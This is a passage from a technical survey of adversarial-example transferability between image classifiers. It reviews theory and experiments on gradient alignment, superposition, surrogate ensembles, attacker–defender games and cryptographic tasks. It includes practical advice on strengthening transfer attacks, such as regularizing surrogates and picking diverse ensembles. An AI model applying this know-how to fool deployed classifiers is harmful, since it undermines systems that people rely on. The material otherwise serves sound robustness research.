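In this example, smoothness matters much more than the cosine. When β is 0.4, the bound is 11% even for two identical models, where a transfer attack is the same as a white-box attack. The theorem therefore limits transfer mainly because accurate, smooth models with short gradients are hard to attack even directly.

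### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

Suppose the surrogate's loss rises only along a coordinate s, while the target's loss is 2t + (β/2)s². At the origin, the two gradients are perpendicular, so the first-order estimate predicts no transfer. A step of 0.5 along s still raises the target's loss by β/8, which is 0.05 when β is 0.4 and 1.0 when β is 8. The first-order estimate for a white-box attack with the same budget is also 1.0.

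*TRS* makes a similar point about decision boundaries. Suppose two boundaries are fine staircases that descend along the same diagonal, with one running horizontally wherever the other runs vertically. They are at right angles almost everywhere, but so close together that an attack that clearly crosses one also crosses the other.

The paper tested this on ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image together. One version of the training pushed the cosines between the networks' gradients toward zero. The full version also penalized large gradients anywhere near each training image, to make the networks smoother. On CIFAR-10, under the one-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.02, the cosine-only ensemble had 56.1% accuracy and the full version had 44.2%. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each, the cosine-only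 ensemble's accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.01, while the full version's was 50.5%. One would expect this from the curved example, since orthogonal gradients at the starting point do not constrain the later steps. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness, because the penalty also shrinks the gradients, which makes each network harder to attack by itself.

### A lower bound that guarantees little

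The same paper proves that the probability of transfer is at least

(1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α)/(c_G + ε)] × √(2 − 2S_min)

The attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most α. The two models have risks η_F and η_G, and S_min is the smallest cosine between their gradients over all inputs and labels.

The constants c_F and c_G are usually negative and reflect how far the attack must move an input. For one model and one input, this distance is roughly the loss of the attacker's label on the original input minus the lowest loss of any label on the altered input, all divided by the length of the gradient. −c_F is the distance for the surrogate's easiest input, and −c_G is the distance for the target's hardest input. To allow for curvature, the theorem subtracts βε²/2 from the loss difference for the surrogate and adds it for the target before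 dividing. The proof also requires −c_G to be smaller than ε.

Suppose the budget is 0.5, the attack always works on the surrogate, both risks are 1%, and the two distances are 0.45 and 0.1. The theorem then guarantees 68% transfer if the cosine is at least 0.99 everywhere and 30% if it is at least 0.9, but gives no guarantee if it can fall to 0.75.

That example needed a very favorable pair of distances. The bound can be positive only if the surrogate's easiest input to attack needs a larger perturbation than the target's hardest one. Two identical models can never meet this condition, so the theorem guarantees them no transfer, even though every successful attack on one works on the other. The formula increases with the cosine, as the paper emphasizes, but it is of little use for predicting a transfer rate.

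An appendix gives a guarantee that doesn't involve gradients, for two classifiers with risk at most r. If the distribution of attacked inputs is within total variation distance ρ of the natural one, an attack that fails on one classifier with probability δ fails on the other with probability at most δ + 2r + ρ. This bound is informative only for attacks that change the true label of many inputs, such as turning 3s into real 7s. If an attack leaves the true labels unchanged, the first classifier errs on at most a share r + ρ of the attacked inputs, so δ is at least 1 − r − ρ. The bound is then at least 1, which holds for any probability.

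### Why separately trained models might have similar gradients

None of these results explains why two separately trained networks should have aligned gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an influential answer, that networks rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the label in natural images but that a small perturbation can change. In their best-known experiment, they altered images to make a network see a wrong class, labelled the images with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified unaltered images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes that a second network could use. If networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns, a change to those patterns should affect them all, but the experiment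 does not measure how many patterns two ordinary networks share.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on natural inputs, which contain few features at a time, but an attacker can add up many small effects. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of the others by 0.05 raises that feature by 0.5.

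Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, which is called superposition, and vulnerability rose with it (a correlation of about 0.99). Adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples, reduced the packing. The evidence from a ResNet-18 is less direct because they could not control superposition there. Tools for separating a network's features worked better on adversarially trained versions, which suggests less superposition, and PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. These results concern why a single network is vulnerable. For attacks to transfer, different networks must also pack their features in similar ways, which Gorton and Lewis did not test.

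Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small synthetic networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They argue that correlations in the data determine how a network arranges its features, so similar data should lead to similar interference. As the arrangements in different networks became more similar, the success rate of attacks transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. They also found that PGD attacks closely matched the perturbation their theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because their main networks are linear and the predicted perturbation is itself a gradient, so an attack that follows gradients should come close to it.

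Their formula for the best attack depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, so rotating a network's whole internal representation leaves the best attack on the input unchanged. Two networks could therefore share attacks on pixels but not on internal activations, which would help explain the pattern that *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reported. Neither paper tests whether superposition causes transfer between full-size image networks.

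### A test on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) makes it possible to check the alignment account on larger models. It compares four image classifiers of different designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For each image, the study computes a sensitivity map for each model, which records the sign of the loss gradient at every pixel value as +1 or −1, or 0 where the gradient is negligible. It then computes the cosine between two models' maps. This is a reasonable measure of alignment for attacks under the max norm, where signs matter most.

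The cosines were near zero when at least one of the two classifiers was ordinary, and consistently positive when both were adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues then ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 per pixel value on 500 images that all the models had classified correctly.

| Surrogate | Target | Share of attacked images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three other ordinary classifiers | 2.8% on average |
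| Adversarially trained classifiers | Each other | 5.8% on average |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.6% |

The difference between 2.8% and 5.8% understates the effect, because adversarially trained targets are much harder to fool. White-box attacks on them succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so transfer attacks achieved about 18% of the white-box rate on average. White-box PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 every time. If the other ordinary classifiers are about as easy to fool, transfer attacks on ordinary classifiers achieved roughly 3% of the white-box rate. Transfer was higher where gradients were more aligned, as the first-order account predicts. But about 94% of the attacks between adversarially trained classifiers still failed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, "One Breach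 Exposes the Family".

The two ResNet-50 rows are harder to explain by alignment. A cosine is the same in both directions, but the attack succeeded on 28 of the 500 images from the adversarially trained model to the ordinary one, and on 2 in the other direction. Part of the difference is because the ordinary model is easier to fool, but even as a share of the white-box rate, transfer was more than four times higher from the adversarially trained model (5.6% against 1.2%). The counts are small, but the direction fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that some surrogates produce better attacks regardless of the target. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models are sensitive mainly in the regions that show the object, where ordinary models also react, while attacks on ordinary models spread over pixels that a robust model ignores.

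OPS, an attack designed for transfer, also transferred much better than PGD between ordinary classifiers (14.3% against 2.8%), but about equally well between adversarially trained ones (5.9% against 5.8%). Ordinary classifiers therefore share more weaknesses than plain PGD finds, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to those weaknesses.

Transfer was much stronger when the models had more in common. Wang and colleagues built systems that answer questions about images, changing only the part that encodes the image. Attacks crafted using one adversarially trained encoder, FARE, succeeded 11.6% of the time on another, SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for white-box attacks on SimCLIP. They also tested purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Attacks crafted using one purifier fooled systems with other purifiers 58% to 96% of the time. All the purifier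 systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it, so this result is little evidence about transfer between separately trained models.

The near-zero cosines between ordinary classifiers fit poorly with both explanations of alignment, since shared non-robust features or similar superposition should make ordinary networks sensitive to the same changes. A very small cosine can still matter, because two random directions in an image with 150,000 values typically have a cosine of only about 0.003. The four classifiers also differ in design, and Stevinson and colleagues predict transfer only where networks arrange their features in similar ways.

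## From a few surrogate models to a whole hypothesis class

The results so far concern one surrogate and one target. An attacker with several surrogates can look for a perturbation that fools all of them, hoping it will also fool an unseen target. This is a learning problem in which the surrogates are the training sample and the target is the test example.

### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into a theorem. They assume that surrogates and targets come from the same probability distribution over models, such as the distribution of networks that one training process might produce. The population risk of an altered input is its average loss over that distribution, and its empirical risk is its average loss over the N surrogates. The attacker cannot compute the population risk, so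 they maximize the empirical risk. The transferability error is the highest population risk that any altered input within the perturbation budget can reach, minus the population risk of the altered input the attacker found.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If an attacker with three surrogates finds a perturbation that fools all three but only 65% of all models, while the best perturbation would fool 80%, the transferability error is the difference, 0.15. A nearly useless attack can also have a small error. If no perturbation fools more than 5% of models, the error is at most 0.05.

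The attacker's perturbation does at least as well on the surrogates as the perturbation that works best on the population. It can only do worse on the population if the surrogate average differs from the population average for at least one of these two perturbations. If the two averages are within 0.05 of each other for every allowed input, the transferability error is at most 0.10.

### What the bound depends on

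Yao and colleagues adapt Rademacher complexity, a tool from learning theory, to bound how misleading the surrogates can be. Each surrogate is assigned heads or tails by a coin toss. An input's score is the total loss of the "heads" surrogates minus the total loss of the "tails" surrogates, divided by N. The complexity is the highest score any input can reach, averaged over all possible tosses. If some input fools exactly the "heads" surrogates for every pattern of tosses, the complexity is 0.5, and an attacker can easily find a perturbation that works only on the surrogates at hand. If the surrogates always fail together, the complexity is about 0.1 for 16 of them and keeps falling as N grows.

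Let R be this complexity and let losses lie between 0 and β. With one free constant set to 2, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the transferability error is at most

4R + √((36β²/N) · ln(4√2 · √H / δ))

H equals 1 when the surrogates are independent draws and grows as they become more dependent. The bound includes this term because 16 copies of one network have low complexity but give the attacker no more information than one copy.

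Surrogates are usually dependent, because networks trained for similar tasks tend to do well or badly on the same inputs. Yao and colleagues consider a simplified example where some surrogates are fixed and the rest vary freely. If the fixed ones make up a constant share of the ensemble, the second term doesn't shrink to zero as more surrogates are added. With a share of 10%, the term stays above 1.1β even if each model has only two possible parameter settings. The bound then guarantees nothing, because transferability error can never exceed β anyway.

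For fully connected networks with l layers, R is at most (√(2l·ln 2) + 1)·B·T/√N, where B is the length of the longest input and T is the product of each layer's largest weight norm. Simpler surrogates, with smaller weights, therefore give a tighter bound.

The bound is too loose to predict a transfer rate. With independent surrogates, β = 1 and δ = 5%, the second term is about √(170/N), which is above 1 for any N up to 170. The first term is worse, because for three layers with weight norms of 3 and inputs of length 10, the formula for R gives a nontrivial guarantee only with more than ten million surrogates. The theorem is more useful for showing which properties of an ensemble matter.

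### Diverse surrogates and diverse answers

Yao and colleagues also split the population risk into two parts. With a squared loss, the risk equals the squared error of the models' average output, which they call vulnerability, plus the variance of the models' outputs, which they call diversity. They therefore advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

The split is correct, but the advice does not follow from it. The diversity is the variance of outputs across the whole population of models on one input, and the attacker's choice of surrogates affects it only through the perturbation they produce. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the correct output is 1. If an input fools every model completely, so that they all output −1, the risk is 4 and the diversity is 0. If half the models output −1 and the rest output 1, the vulnerability and the diversity are both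 1, and the risk is 2.

The better argument for varied surrogates is the independence term in the bound. The distinction also helps with a disagreement that Yao and colleagues describe, between researchers who make surrogates more diverse and others who reduce the variance between their gradients. The two can be compatible, because an attacker may want surrogates that have little in common and a perturbation that harms them all. (Neither sense of diversity is the gradient diversity that *TRS* used for defense.)

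### Experiments with many surrogates

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. There was one network for each combination of six designs, three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The target was a separately trained ResNet-18. Adding surrogates, up to 18 in one attack, raised the success rate on all three collections. But they added the fully connected networks before the convolutional ones, which are closer in design to the target, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of surrogates. The variance of the outputs mattered little. On CIFAR-10 it was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability term and sometimes fell as the ensemble grew.

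Making the surrogates simpler strengthened the attack only up to a point. When Yao and colleagues capped the size of the weights, average accuracy under attack was 92% with the tightest cap, 78% with a moderate one and 80% with the loosest. In a test on ImageNet, they retrained three surrogates with a loss that led to smaller weights. This raised the average success rates of three attacks by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points on the five targets that were not surrogates.

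In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 public image classifiers as surrogates to attack seven others. For each of 100 images, the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label while changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of surrogates doubled. This cannot continue indefinitely, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

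They also prove that, for a large number N of independent surrogates, the gap in loss between the attacker's perturbation and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They acknowledge that public models trained on ImageNet are not independent draws, so the theorem does not explain the measured pattern. The theorem also relies on a standard result for optima strictly inside the allowed region, whereas attacks usually push many pixels to the limit of the budget.

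Liu and colleagues found that when they averaged the surrogates' gradients, the average shrank toward zero as they added models, and the attack stopped improving. Wang and colleagues found near-zero cosines between the gradients of ordinary classifiers, and the average of 25 equally long gradients at right angles to one another is only a fifth as long as each. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem with an attack that favors directions on which the gradients agree.

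### Do surrogates that generalize better produce better attacks?

An attack scheme developed on a sample of training images may work less well on new ones. *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wang and Farnia, 2023) bounds this drop, called the generalization error. An attack's score is the average loss of whichever target in a class withstands it best, and its generalization error is its score on the training images minus its score on new ones. The bound shrinks as the number of training images grows, and it increases with the spectral norms of the surrogate's weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

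The theorem does not establish how well an attack works in the first place. The experiments measure a different kind of generalization, the surrogate's own drop in accuracy between training and test images. Wang and Farnia adversarially trained surrogates on half of the training data and trained ordinary targets on the other half. They tried to narrow the surrogate's accuracy gap either by limiting the spectral norms or by early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out images peaks. The table gives results for PGD attacks on a VGG-16 network, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

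| Images and surrogate | Method | Surrogate's accuracy gap (points) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Spectral limit | 54.5 → 34.2 | 10.5% → 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Early stopping | 57.9 → 6.1 | 9.8% → 15.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Inception | Spectral limit | 60.2 → 49.4 | 30.3% → 33.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Inception | Early stopping | 64.6 → 13.7 | 28.3% → 33.0% |
| SVHN, Inception | Spectral limit | 34.2 → 11.5 | 19.3% → 33.9% |
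| SVHN, Inception | Early stopping | 34.1 → 5.7 | 20.7% → 29.8% |

Both methods improved transfer in every case, so an attacker should regularize their surrogates, but it is less clear that better generalization is the reason. In all six combinations of images and surrogate that Wang and Farnia tested, early stopping closed more of the accuracy gap than the spectral limit did. Yet PGD attacks transferred better to VGG-16 with early stopping in only one (CIFAR-10 with an Inception surrogate, 19.8% against 15.0%). The spectral limit also makes a network smoother, and Demontis and colleagues had already found that strongly regularized surrogates, whose losses are more stable, transfer better. Wang and Farnia also cite earlier work in which the surrogates with the best accuracy on clean test images did not give the highest transfer rate.

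### A game against every classifier in a class

Transferability error is an average over models. If 90% of possible targets share one weakness and the other 10% share a different one, the attack with the best average may never fool a target from the smaller group. An attacker who wants a guarantee for every target has to plan for the worst case.

Bose and colleagues describe this as a game. The attacker chooses a generator g, which takes an input x, its label y and some random numbers z, and returns an altered input within the budget. The opponent then picks the classifier f in a hypothesis class F that copes best with the altered inputs. The attacker solves

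max over g, min over f in F, of the average of ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)

If the value of this game is v, every classifier in F has an average loss of at least v on the generator's inputs.

The random numbers matter for the same reason as the coin toss in the threshold example. Take the two linear classifiers from the section on geometry, which score an input (s, t) as 0.995s + 0.1t and −0.995s + 0.1t. At the point (0, 1), an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can fool the first by stepping left or the second by stepping right, but no step fools both. An attacker who can see the target always succeeds, while one who cannot does best by choosing the direction with a fair coin, which fools either classifier with probability 1/2.

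In this example, seeing the target doubles the guaranteed success rate. Bose and colleagues give conditions under which seeing it does not change the value of the game. The loss and the distance measure must be convex, the generator may be any function that respects the budget, and F must contain every weighted average of its members. The game then has an equilibrium, so some classifier in F has loss at most v even against an attacker who knows it completely. Against that classifier, a transfer attack can do as much damage as a white-box one.

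The averaging condition can make the guarantee much weaker. The average of the two classifiers above scores an input as 0.1t, and no step of 0.2 fools it. Once F includes this classifier, the attacker can no longer guarantee any errors.

Letting the defender randomize as well is another way to remove the advantage of seeing the target. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides can randomize. In the example, a defender who picks one of the two original classifiers by a coin toss limits the attacker to a success rate of 1/2, provided the attacker cannot see the result.

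### What the best attack looks like

For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, Bose and colleagues solve the game under the max norm. The attacker first finds the linear classifier w\* that does best against attacks on itself. The attacker then shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases w\*'s loss, which moves the averages of the two classes toward each other. This attack needs no randomness and resembles the shift between class averages that Tramèr and colleagues used. The result requires every weight in w\* to be non-zero. This is restrictive because defending against max-norm attacks adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and such penalties often set some weights to exactly zero.

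Perdomo and Singer's *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) uses multiplicative weights to compute an equilibrium for a finite set of classifiers. The attacker gives each classifier a weight, finds the best perturbation against the weighted set, raises the weights of the classifiers it failed to fool, and repeats. Choosing at random among these perturbations approximates the best mixed attack.

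An attacker who can submit several inputs can use them all instead of choosing one at random. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) ask how many different altered versions of an image are needed to fool a given share of a pool of models. This number is closely related to the success probability of a random attack. If k inputs together fool every model in the pool, picking one of the k at random fools each model with probability at least 1/k. Conversely, if a random attack fools each of 20 models with probability at least 1/2, five inputs are enough to fool them all. Five independent draws leave at most 20/32 models unfooled on average, which is less than one, so some set of five must fool all 20.

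In tests on MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues needed more inputs to fool pools of models with more varied designs and training. They then trained 20 varied networks on 240,000 digits labelled by a single "teacher" network. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. Their method finds only an upper limit on this number, so part of the fall could have happened because shared attacks became easier to find.

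### A known class and enough optimization

The guarantee weakens as the class grows, since a larger class gives the opponent more classifiers to choose from. If F contains even one classifier that is both accurate and robust, v is close to zero. Bose and colleagues add a term to the game that favors classifiers with good accuracy on ordinary data, but a robust and accurate classifier passes that test too. So for a flexible network design, the worst-case guarantee may be almost empty, even if the attack fools nearly every network that ordinary training produces.

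The equilibrium result also does not cover neural networks of a fixed design, because the average of two such networks is generally not another network of that design. Bose and colleagues train a generator network and a classifier against each other in the hope of approaching an equilibrium, but no theorem guarantees this. The results can depend heavily on the training. With a Wide ResNet as the training opponent, their first generator caused an error rate of 40.8% on a VGG-16 target, compared with 69.1% for the best existing attack, and a revised version reached 86.2%.

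In a test that fits the theory fairly closely, the attacker knew the target's design but not its training images. The generator succeeded 87.0% of the time against ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0% for the best existing attack. When the attacker had the full training data, two existing attacks did better than the generator, reaching 99.9% compared with its 98.5%.

### Targets outside the class

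The value of the game gives no guarantee for a target outside F, and an attack can fail badly against one. On the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues, for example, standard attacks on the linear model did not fool the quadratic one. The attacker can enlarge F to include more possible targets, but the guarantee then becomes weaker.

An average-case guarantee weakens more gradually. Suppose 30% of possible targets are of a kind that never appears among the surrogates. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, the average loss over all targets is then at most 0.3 lower than the average over the population the surrogates came from. For a target known to belong to that 30%, there is again no guarantee.

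In practice, attacks often fool classifiers outside the hypothesis class they were built for. Bose and colleagues trained a generator against a ResNet-18 and tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with other architectures. The error rates in these tests include images that the target network misclassified even without the attack.

| Target | Error on clean images | Best existing attack | Generator from the game |
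|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 77.4% | 93.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 6.8% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.2% | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 9.9% | 85.8% | 88.4% |

All of these targets are convolutional networks trained on the same data, so the functions they compute may differ less than their architectures do. A change in training had a much larger effect. Against a publicly available, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the generator raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

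Newer tests include transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations made for one ResNet caused four other ResNets to misclassify 82% to 91% of the same images, but the perturbations transferred much less well to vision transformers. A review of transfer attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), likewise found that ensemble attacks were consistently strong against convolutional networks and less predictable against transformers.

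A defender can exploit this by choosing a model unlike the surrogates an attacker would probably use. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that fit the same data almost equally well. It proves that for linear models with common losses, how well an attack transfers from one model to another depends directly on how similar the two models are. In its experiments, as attacks on the original model grew stronger, the models that withstood them best were less and less similar to the original.

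## Learning tasks that provably admit or exclude a Transferable Attack

Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task admits a Transferable Attack or an Adversarial Defense, provided the party that moves first (the attacker in an attack, the defender in a defense) has about quadratically more computation than its opponents. Their theorem doesn't determine which of the two a given task admits. Researchers have settled this for a few tasks, most of which they built from encryption schemes for this purpose.

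A Transferable Attack produces inputs, without access to the defender's model, that fool every defender up to a given circuit size (the number of gates in its computation) and look natural to all of them. An Adversarial Defense is a published model with a rule for flagging inputs, such that every attacker up to a given size either fails to fool the model or produces inputs that are flagged at a different rate from natural ones.

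### A label beside its encryption

Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Encryption is random, so encrypting the same bit twice gives different ciphertexts. The scheme is secure if no circuit of polynomial size (one whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length) can distinguish an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 noticeably better than by guessing.

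Gluch and colleagues build a learning task from such a scheme. A natural input consists of the public key, an unencrypted bit and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted, so a classifier that outputs the unencrypted bit never errs on natural inputs.

The attacker takes a natural input and replaces the clear bit with a coin toss. Half the time, the new bit contradicts the ciphertext, and a classifier that reads the clear bit is wrong. No defender of polynomial size can do noticeably better than 50%, because the clear bit now carries no information about the label, and recovering the label from the ciphertext would break the encryption. Detecting that the clear bit contradicts the ciphertext would also break the encryption. More labelled examples don't help the defender, since anyone with the public key can produce them.

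The attacker must toss a coin to decide whether to flip the bit, because if it always flipped the bit, a defender who expected this could answer with the opposite of the clear bit and always be right. With two labels, no attack can force an error rate above 50%, since a defender can always guess at random.

This attacker needs no computing advantage. With one natural input and one coin toss, it beats defenders of any polynomial size. It changes at most one bit, so the attack also works under a tight limit on perturbations. A classifier with the secret key built in exists and is perfectly robust, but no defender of polynomial size can find it.

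### Extending any task

Gluch and colleagues then show how to add the same weakness to any task with two labels. If the task is to tell cat photographs from dog photographs, for example, the construction attaches the public key and an encryption of 0 to every natural photograph. The correct label of an extended input is the original label if the ciphertext encrypts 0 and the opposite label if it encrypts 1.

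Natural inputs keep their labels because their ciphertexts all encrypt 0, so the extended task is learnable exactly when the original is. The attacker keeps the photograph unchanged and replaces the ciphertext with an encryption of a random bit. The correct label then flips half the time, and no polynomial-size defender can tell when.

If some defender were right noticeably more than half the time, it would be right that often on at least one particular photograph. Anyone who knew that photograph's original label could then compare it with the defender's answer and work out which bit the ciphertext probably holds, which would break the encryption.

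### Points near a line on a circle

The defender's data and computing power make almost no difference in either of these tasks. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier built a task in which they matter a great deal. That task needs fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone run a program on encrypted data and get an encrypted result without decrypting the data. This is probably a stronger assumption than public-key encryption.

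The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the center separates the positive points from the negative ones. Half of the natural examples show an unencrypted point and its label. The other half show an encrypted point and its encrypted label. A learner can find the line from the unencrypted examples and then run its classifier on encrypted points, which produces encrypted labels. Many ciphertexts encrypt the same label, so an encrypted point has many valid answers. The task's error oracle, the function that decides whether an answer is valid, checks an answer by decrypting it. Because there are many valid answers, this is not a classification task, and the theorem about attacks and defenses does not cover it.

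A learner with K examples can typically place the line with an error rate of about 1/K, and all its mistakes lie close to the true line. The attacker targets that region. Suppose the attacker's own classifier has an error rate of e = 0.01.

1. The attacker spends about 1/e, or 100, examples and steps of computation to find the line with an error of about 1%.
2. It picks a random point from a narrow band around its line that holds about 1% of the circle, and encrypts the point.
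3. It sends this encrypted point with probability 1/2, and otherwise sends an ordinary point in the clear. This matches the natural mixture of clear and encrypted inputs.

The defender may use about 1/e², or 10,000, steps. The proof sketch puts its error rate on natural inputs at about 10e², or 0.1%, at least. Nearly all of those mistakes fall inside the attacker's band, so the defender errs on about 0.1%/1% = 10% of points there. Half of the attacker's inputs come from the band, so the defender errs on about 5%, or 5e, of the attacker's inputs. That is 50 times its error rate on natural inputs, even though it had 100 times the attacker's budget. It also exceeds 2e, the rate *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* requires for a Transferable Attack.

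The task needs unencrypted examples so that the attacker can learn where the line is and choose points near it. It also needs encrypted examples, because otherwise the defender would notice that the attacker's points cluster around the line.

The numbers for e = 0.01 show only how the budgets scale, because the sketch ignores constants. In the formal theorem, the attacker has 1,000/e^1.3 gates and the defender has 1/(100e²). At e = 0.01, this is about 400,000 gates for the attacker and 100 for the defender. The attacker has fewer gates than the defender only when e is below about 0.00000007.

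One constant in the proof is also wrong. A lemma states that a learner with K examples gets its error down to 1/(2K) at most 3% of the time, but a learner that picks the middle of the range of lines consistent with its examples does so about 63% of the time. The theorem still holds if the defender's budget is about 30 times smaller, and the scaling with e stays the same.

### From a Transferable Attack to cryptography

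These constructions build attacks from cryptography. Głuch and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, which applies when the task is learnable within the attacker's budget and defenders are at least as large as the attacker. If such a task admits a Transferable Attack, the distributions of natural inputs and of the attacker's inputs are statistically far apart, yet no defender within the size bound can distinguish them.

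By definition, the defender must be unable to distinguish the attacker's inputs from natural ones. The two distributions are still far apart, because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on a batch of natural inputs and many on a batch of the attacker's. The defender cannot use this difference to detect the attack, because counting mistakes requires the ground truth, which the defender does not have.

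The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose learning succeeds with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability c, and the attacker sends q inputs at a time. The theorem puts the distance at no less than

½ · (p + c − 1 − exp(−eq/3))

The formal version of the circle task has p = c = 0.9 and q = 16/e, which gives about 0.40. For the task with the clear bit, a direct calculation gives a distance of 0.5, because half of the attacker's inputs contain a contradiction and no natural input does.

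Oded Goldreich showed in 1990 that pairs of this kind exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do, provided that efficient programs can sample from both distributions. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and much of cryptography is built on such generators. Głuch and colleagues point out that their theorem does not automatically yield a generator, because sampling from their distributions requires a supply of natural inputs. A Transferable Attack on photographs, for example, might depend on having a camera. The theorem still shows that a Transferable Attack must rely on the defender's limited computing power, since an unlimited defender could detect any difference of this size.

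### A defense that flags every mistake

Some tasks exclude Transferable Attacks. Gluch and colleagues describe a simple defense for a finite hypothesis class that contains the ground truth. The defender draws labelled examples, keeps them private and publishes a classifier f from the class that fits them all. The defender then flags an input if any two classifiers in the class fit all the examples but disagree on that input. Since f and the ground truth both fit the examples, the defender flags every input on which f is wrong, however much computation the attacker uses.

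In a simple case, the defender learns a threshold on a line, and the true threshold is 0.50. If the highest negative example is 0.49 and the lowest positive one is 0.51, only the inputs between them are undecided. The defender's threshold lies in that gap, so all of its mistakes do too. Only the 2% of natural inputs that fall in the gap set off the flag, but an attacker who sends only mistakes sets it off every time.

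The general guarantee for thresholds is similar. Suppose the defender has enough examples that, with 99% probability, every threshold that fits them has at most 1% error. The rule then flags at most 3% of natural inputs on average. If an attacker makes f err on at least 10% of inputs, the rule flags the attacker's inputs at least 7 percentage points more often than natural ones.

For richer classes, the examples may leave almost every input undecided, so the rule flags natural inputs too and is useless. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* handles any class of bounded VC dimension by letting the defender judge a large batch of inputs together. The defender uses a 2020 algorithm by Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser that rejects inputs in the batch on which f might be wrong.

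On a natural batch, this algorithm rejects at most a fraction e/2 of the inputs with high probability. On any batch, f misclassifies at most a fraction e/2 of the inputs without the algorithm rejecting them. The defender flags the whole batch if the algorithm rejects more than 2e/3 of it. An attacker who avoids the flag can therefore cause errors on at most 2e/3 + e/2, or about 1.2e, of the batch, however much computation they have. With VC dimension 10 and e = 0.01, the formula in the proof requires about 53 million labelled examples and an equally large batch.

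The encryption task seems to contradict this result, because it admits a Transferable Attack against every defender of polynomial size even though its ground truths also have a modest VC dimension. A pair of keys determines the ground truth, so keys with k bits in total allow at most 2^k ground truths. Labelling m points in every possible way takes 2^m classifiers, so the VC dimension is at most k.

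The defense has to search the class for classifiers that fit the data, and the proof assumes that an efficient program can do this. In the encryption task, this search means finding the secret key. A bounded VC dimension therefore limits how many examples the defender needs, but it excludes a Transferable Attack against defenders of limited size only if the search is also feasible.

### Earlier work on computation and robustness

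The link between computation and robustness predates Transferable Attacks. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) built a task that a simple linear classifier can solve and where a moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. They proved that any algorithm that learns only by querying statistical averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier. They believed the same was true of all algorithms but could not prove it.

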